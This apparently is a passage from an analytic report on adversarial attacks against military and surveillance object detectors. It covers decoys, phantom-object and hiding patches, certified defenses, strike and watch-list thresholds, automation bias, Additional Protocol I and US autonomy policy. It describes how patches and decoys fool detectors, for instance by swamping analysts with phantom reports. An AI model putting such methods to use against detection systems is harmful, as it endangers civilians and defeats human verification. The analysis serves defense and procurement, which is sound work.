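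Decoys aimed at trained detectors are newer. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) described fake air-defence positions with mannequins along roads in occupied Ukraine. According to *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, the mannequins are meant to distract drones with machine vision. Neither this report nor Moore's example of the tyres gives a detection rate.

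The tests of driver-assistance systems with projected pedestrians come closest to such a measurement, but a flat image on a road is much more like a painted silhouette than an inflatable tank with a real shadow.

A fairly simple direct test would be to photograph real vehicles and decoys from the same heights and angles, run several detectors on the pictures, and report how often each detector draws a "tank" box around each type. The results at different heights would show where the visible differences disappear. A certificate's benchmark score can't replace this test, because the score depends on how the annotators labelled the decoys.

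### Evidence beyond the picture

An analyst who suspects a decoy can look for evidence that a single photograph doesn't contain.

Radar is most useful against painted silhouettes, because synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, shows that they have no height. An ordinary high-resolution photograph is often enough too. The War Zone expected the Engels paintings to fool only low-resolution satellites. A thermal camera can tell a plain inflatable from a vehicle that has just been running, but a real tank that has stood still overnight may be about as cold as the inflatable.

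Manufacturers have responded to these checks. The Chinese company Gauss advertises inflatables that imitate the heat and radio signature of real equipment, according to Militarnyi. Militarnyi cites no independent test of the manufacturer's claim, though Brüggmann treats it as established.

Movement is harder to fake. A tank that drives across a field isn't an inflatable. Staying still is weaker evidence that something is a decoy, because real equipment also stands still for long periods. Some of the bombers at Engels, for example, were undergoing maintenance and could not fly. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that a convincing decoy would have to mimic an aircraft's "pattern of life" as well as its signature. An inflatable F-35 that never takes off, and that no fuel truck ever visits, will look suspicious after a few days of satellite passes. Activity around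 a decoy can also reveal it, as happened when the helicopters landed on Russia's painted fighters.

Tracks on the ground can mislead too. In May 1999, Haun saw heavy-vehicle tracks in the mud leading from empty earth berms, like those the Serbs dug for tanks, to a large metal barn. He inferred that the barn contained armoured vehicles. When he returned in 2010 to question witnesses, they confirmed the strikes he had reported on vehicles he had seen, but not the one strike for which he had relied on such clues.

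A longer history or a second viewpoint helps more. WinFuture's *Rätsel nach 4 Jahren gelöst* (2026) reports that for about four years, unidentified fighter jets on Chinese air bases puzzled people who studied satellite images, until photographs from the ground showed that the jets were dummies.

How carefully an object is hidden is also a clue to whether it is real. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy launchers that Russian troops had left in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. A drone crew that knows this may treat an easily visible launcher as a reason to search the surrounding trees, though the Russians could respond by leaving a real launcher in the open.

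Combining several kinds of evidence makes a decoy more expensive, because its maker has to imitate all of them. The limit for small phantoms still applies in a more general form. If a decoy and a real target give the same readings in every sensor throughout the observation, no method can tell them apart. Gauss also sells inflatable hangars and camouflage shelters that give off heat, so they seem to have equipment inside. A detector that reports a shelter is right, but it would be a mistake to infer that the shelter contains a tank.

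## Which guarantee matters more for targeting, and which for surveillance?

When a detector looks only for tanks and its operators have time to check every report, protection from phantom objects matters more for targeting, because strikes are irreversible, and protection from hiding matters more for surveillance, because nobody checks on an object the detector never reported. These priorities don't hold when the detector must also find civilians or when it produces more reports than people can check.

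### When a detection justifies acting

Let p be the probability that a reported object is real. Acting on a false report costs C_false, and ignoring a real object costs C_miss. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and ignoring the report costs p × C_miss, so acting is the better choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed vehicle, the probability threshold for striking is 10/11, or about 91%. If acting only means pointing a camera at the spot, and a needless look is a twentieth as bad as a missed vehicle, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

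The detector's confidence score differs from p, but engineers can use the score to estimate p by checking on a test set how often boxes with a score near 0.9 are correct. A phantom-object attack makes this estimate unreliable because the attacker optimises the score. An operator might then give a report a 90% chance of being correct when it is probably false. Certified precision would help by setting a minimum for the average p across a list of reports.

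For example, suppose a drone surveys an area with 100 military vehicles. Its detector has a recall of 0.9 and makes 50 false reports. A hiding attack cuts recall to 0.5, while a phantom-object attack adds 200 false reports.

| Situation | Real vehicles reported | False reports | Precision | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 50 | 64% | 10 |
| Hiding | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Phantoms | 90 | 250 | 26% | 10 |

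None of these comes near the 91% threshold for a strike list, even without an attack. If a commander struck everything on the list anyway, the phantoms would raise the number of wrong strikes from 50 to 250. The hiding attack would leave it at 50 but let 40 more vehicles escape. If a missed vehicle counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong strike as 10, the hiding attack adds 40 units and the phantoms add 2,000.

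For a watch list, all three pass the 5% threshold, so every report is worth checking. Hiding still adds harm equal to 40 misses, while 200 needless checks, each a twentieth as harmful as a miss, add harm equal to only 10. With these numbers, hiding does more harm whenever a false report is less than a fifth as harmful as a miss.

This ratio depends on the size of each attack. The detector reports 90 real vehicles, so an attacker can hide at most those 90, but the number of phantoms has no natural limit. If each phantom does a twentieth as much harm as a hidden vehicle, 1,800 phantoms would do as much harm as hiding all 90 vehicles.

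### When analysts run out of time

The watch-list calculation assumes that analysts can check every report. Suppose instead that they have time for only 100 checks before the vehicles move, and that they take the reports in random order. Without an attack, they would find about 64 of the 100 vehicles. Under the hiding attack, they would find 50, since the list has only 100 reports and they could check them all. Under the phantom-object attack, they would find about 26.

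The phantoms therefore leave 74 vehicles unseen, although the detector missed only 10. In this example, phantoms do more harm than hiding unless the analysts can make about 190 checks. For an overloaded surveillance team, a limit on phantoms also protects against missed objects.

Checking the most confident reports first would help on ordinary images, but phantoms can have very high scores. If all 200 phantoms scored higher than the real vehicles, the first 100 checks would find no real vehicles. But an attack on this scale would be difficult. Phantoms usually appear on the patch itself, so the attacker would need many posters or have to fool the detector in many frames. Analysts might also become suspicious if 200 vehicles appeared in one corner of a field.

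Sensor time is limited too. If a security camera turns towards each detection and zooms in for 20 seconds, three phantoms a minute occupy it fully. An intruder may need only one well-timed phantom at the far end of the fence to turn the camera away.

A false report from a surveillance system can also do much more harm than prompting a needless check if armed officers respond to it. In October 2025, an AI gun-detection camera system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps, and armed police handcuffed him. School security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and reported it. Nobody had used a patch or tried to deceive the system.

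### Why the class can reverse the answer

In targeting, the simple answer holds only for the class that the weapon is meant to hit. A detector that supports strikes should also find people and objects that the weapon must avoid, and for those the costs are reversed:

| Class | If the detector misses it | If the detector reports a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicle | It escapes or attacks | A strike hits empty ground, or whatever is really there |
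| Civilian or protected object | A strike may go ahead and kill people | A lawful strike waits or stops |
| Friendly vehicle | A strike may hit friendly troops | An enemy vehicle may escape |

If a needless delay is a hundredth as bad as killing a civilian, it is better to hold fire whenever the probability that a civilian is present exceeds 1/101, so a 1% chance is enough. A single confidence threshold of 0.5 for both tanks and people would be wrong for at least one of them. ObjectSeeker could use a separate threshold for each class without changing its proof.

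An army might hide civilians from its enemy's detector without meaning to. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed almost every detection in the image, so a similar patch meant to protect a tank could also hide the people walking past it. An army could also do this on purpose, to make its opponent kill civilians and take the blame.

However, a low threshold for civilians makes phantom-object attacks easier. If one "person" box is enough to stop a strike, a crew can protect its tank with a life-size photograph of a person. That is still the better error to risk, because the attacking side can look again from another angle but can't undo a strike on a person it never saw.

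The most harmful phantom is usually a real civilian object with the wrong label. A strike on a phantom tank in an empty field wastes a bomb, but a strike on a bus labeled "tank" could kill everyone on board. If ObjectSeeker is certified for the bus, it will output a "bus" box as well as the false "tank" box. The targeting software could then exclude any target with a protected object nearby, so the guarantee against hiding the bus would also prevent the software from proposing the bus as a tank.

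This rule is a deduction from how ObjectSeeker works, and nobody seems to have tested it. The software would have to check an area around the target, not just look for overlapping boxes, because the guaranteed box may barely touch the bus. Blast and fragments make this wider check necessary anyway. An enemy could also exploit the rule by putting a patch on a real tank that adds a "bus" box, so the rule works best when a human can examine the conflict.

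### Verification and doubt in the law of war

The law of war also requires protection from both errors. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces may directly attack only combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The main rules on precautions are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977).

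Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. They must also call off an attack if it would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and suspend it if the target turns out not to be military. Verifying the target guards against phantom objects and wrong labels. Estimating civilian harm requires a detector or person that doesn't miss civilians.

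The duty to verify adds a third option to the decision rule. Instead of striking or ignoring the report, the operator can look again. If this costs k and settles the question, it is better than both other options when

k < p × C_miss and k < (1 − p) × C_false.

With losses of 1 for a miss, 10 for a wrong strike and 0.05 for a check, checking is best for any p between 5% and 99.5%. All three lists in the example fall well inside this range. A detector's strike list should therefore start as a watch list, and phantoms mainly use up the time available to verify targets.

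Under the treaty, though, a commander may not attack a person who is probably a civilian just because missing a fighter would have very serious consequences. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they aren't contributing to military action.

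Neither article gives a percentage. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50's presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. But since July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

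The presumption that an object is civilian helps little with decoys, because it covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and an inflatable tank isn't one. The protocol permits decoys as a ruse of war, and bombing one in an empty field usually harms nobody. The rules on doubt matter more when a patch makes a detector label a civilian car as military, but certified recall can't resolve the doubt about a particular car.

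### Automatic cueing

The harm from each error also depends on what happens after a detection. In automatic cueing, detections are used to direct a person or another sensor where to look. Checking a false cue takes seconds, while a missed object may never get any attention, so the guarantee against hiding matters more as long as there is time to check the cues.

ObjectSeeker is also best suited to this use, because even a badly fitting box is enough to aim a second camera, unless the box is as large as the whole image. DetectorGuard's alerts are much less useful here because they come without boxes.

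Cueing also needs a limit on phantoms, but a loose one may be enough. If a team can check 200 reports an hour and normally receives 140, it can still check them all if the defense guarantees that no patch can add more than 60 an hour. False reports per hour is a more useful measure here than precision, which also changes with the number of real objects in view.

### Human confirmation

In the second arrangement, the detector proposes a target and a person decides whether to engage it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example. Anduril markets them as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but the operator must still approve or abort each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

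An operator can reject a phantom on the list but can't approve a vehicle missing from it, so human confirmation reduces the need for a guarantee against phantoms but not for one against hiding. Suppose the operator accepts 95% of the real vehicles on the example's list and 10% of the false reports. Precision then rises from 64% to 94% without an attack, from 50% to 90% under hiding, and from 26% to 77% with phantoms. Only the list without an attack passes the 91% threshold. If the operator accepts 40% of the false reports, precision with phantoms is only 46%.

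Experiments on automation suggest that operators may often accept false reports. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them that those instruments were fully reliable.

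People with a good detector may stop looking for objects it misses, and may also accept some of its false detections. The first effect makes hiding attacks worse than one would expect from the detector's recall, since an analyst who would have spotted a vehicle without the detector may no longer look for it.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task with an imperfect automated aid. Overall performance suffered more when the aid often raised false alarms than when it often missed events. Frequent false alarms changed both how participants responded to alarms and how much they relied on the aid when it was silent, while frequent misses mainly changed the latter. An attacker could use phantom objects to teach guards to ignore alarms, and then send a real intruder.

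Rare targets are also easier to overlook. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Adding many phantoms to a list makes real vehicles a smaller share of it, so analysts might reject more real vehicles by mistake.

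Wickens and Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) combined results from 20 studies and found that an aid with a reliability below about 70% was, on average, worse than no aid. Reliability in those studies also counts the cases in which the aid correctly raises no alarm, so the 70% figure isn't a precision threshold. None of these four papers tested analysts against adversarial patches, and the experiments used much simpler tasks than target identification. They show which mistakes to expect, but can't provide the acceptance rates for a military system.

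A patch that looks like coloured noise may be easier for people to reject than these results suggest. But confirmation from the same image protects much less against decoys and natural-looking patches.

Trained soldiers also accept false identifications. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. No enemy deception was involved, but the case is still relevant because operators facing a phantom also see a confident but wrong classification, and because failing to identify a real missile attacking the battery would have been deadly too.

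More sources of evidence don't always help either. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two US Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and Ramos mentions no enemy deception.

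If three checks each accept 10% of false targets independently, only one false target in a thousand passes all three. If the same thing misleads all three checks, as many as one in ten can pass. An operator who looks at the detector's own image, with a red box already around the supposed tank, is not an independent check. A second sensor or another viewing angle is closer to one. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it decide whether to fire.

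### Terminal guidance

In terminal guidance, an operator chooses the target and the weapon's software follows it during the final approach. Just Security describes two versions. The Switchblade 600 is a munition that can circle while it searches for a target. Operators flew earlier models until the final dive, and the software could keep pursuing the chosen target if the radio link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their course and identify targets after losing contact.

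A phantom is most dangerous here because nobody may be able to correct it. If a patch draws the weapon away from the chosen tank, the weapon may hit whatever stands at the new position. Designers can limit this risk by making the software ignore detections far from the tank's position as predicted from previous frames. A guarantee against phantoms would then need to cover only the target's class and the small area the software searches, which is easier to prove than a guarantee for the whole image.

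What a hiding attack does depends on how the weapon responds when it loses the target:

- If it aborts, the attack saves the tank, and the attacker loses a munition.
- If it continues to the tank's last known position, hiding a parked tank achieves little, but the weapon may hit someone who has since moved into the area.
- If it searches for a similar target, a hiding attack can lead directly to a wrong strike, especially if there is a phantom or a mislabelled bus nearby.

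Just Security describes a related problem in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on the formation, so it is unclear whether the drones may look for the individual tanks. A guarantee that every "tank" box contains a real tank would not settle this, because a real tank might belong to a different unit.

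For terminal guidance, the guarantee against phantoms matters more for the target's class, and the guarantee against hiding matters more for people in the impact area. The guarantee against hiding people is hard to obtain because they look small from the air until the last moments before impact.

### What US policy requires

The US rules on autonomy in weapons focus more on wrong strikes than on missed targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the detector on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if analysts later use the detector's reports to choose targets.

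The directive requires armed systems to be tested in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Systems with AI must also resist adversarial attacks and spoofing. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the original 2012 version listed human error and failures in human-machine interaction among the possible causes of unintended engagements. The 2023 version sets no maximum rate for either missed or false detections.

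Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. This exemption reflects the danger of missing a threat, since failing to fire at a missile headed for a base can kill many people. The Patriot case shows that firing by mistake can too.

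The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, so buyers may need to check for a newer text than the one described here. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the risks a hurried revision could pose to US and allied forces, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgment.

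The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. A detector that kept its recall while reporting hundreds of phantom objects could meet that definition if the contract measured only recall. The standards for human control are equally general. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies which detection errors the human must be able to catch.

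The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, which would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could supply the missing evidence on the harm caused by each type of error, but only if it included objects hidden from the detector, which are much harder to notice afterwards than wrong strikes. The Pentagon office that would oversee the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

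Recent policy on air defence against drones has moved towards giving more weight to the risk of not acting. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The order concerns approvals, not detector settings, but it could encourage units to accept more false alarms, since this order requires them to document the risk of inaction but not the risk of acting on a false alarm.

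### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should specify the guarantee separately for each use and class:

| Use | Class | Most important guarantee | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing and watch lists | Vehicles, intruders | Certified recall, including patches on the object | A limit on false reports per hour under attack |
| Alarms that send armed officers | Weapons | A limit on phantoms | Certified recall |
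| Human-confirmed strikes | Military targets | A limit on phantoms and wrong labels | Certified recall |
| Human-confirmed strikes | Civilians, protected objects, friendly forces | Certified recall with the correct label | The rate of needless holds |
| Terminal guidance | The chosen target | No phantoms in the search area | Safe behaviour when the target disappears |
| Terminal guidance | People near the target | Certified recall at each stage of the approach | A tested way to abort |

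Suppliers can already provide certified recall. Until a certificate for phantom boxes exists, a buyer can ask for tests in which attackers who know the defense try to create phantoms of each important class, and for separate tests with decoys. For scenes that should be empty, such as a closed runway, the buyer could also ask for a certificate that no patch can add the label "aircraft" to the image.

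The contract should give the patch size in metres. In a 640-by-480 image that shows 110 metres of ground from left to right, a square patch covering 1% of the pixels is about 9.5 metres wide. When the drone is low enough for the image to show only 20 metres, a patch covering the same share of pixels is 1.7 metres wide. A 3-metre sheet would be within the certified limit at the first height and outside it at the second.

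Results should come from images like those the system will process, and each class should have its own figure. An average over all objects can hide a poor result for ambulances because test sets contain so few of them. If a detector finds all 30 ambulances in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the detector would have to find about 300 ambulances with no misses.
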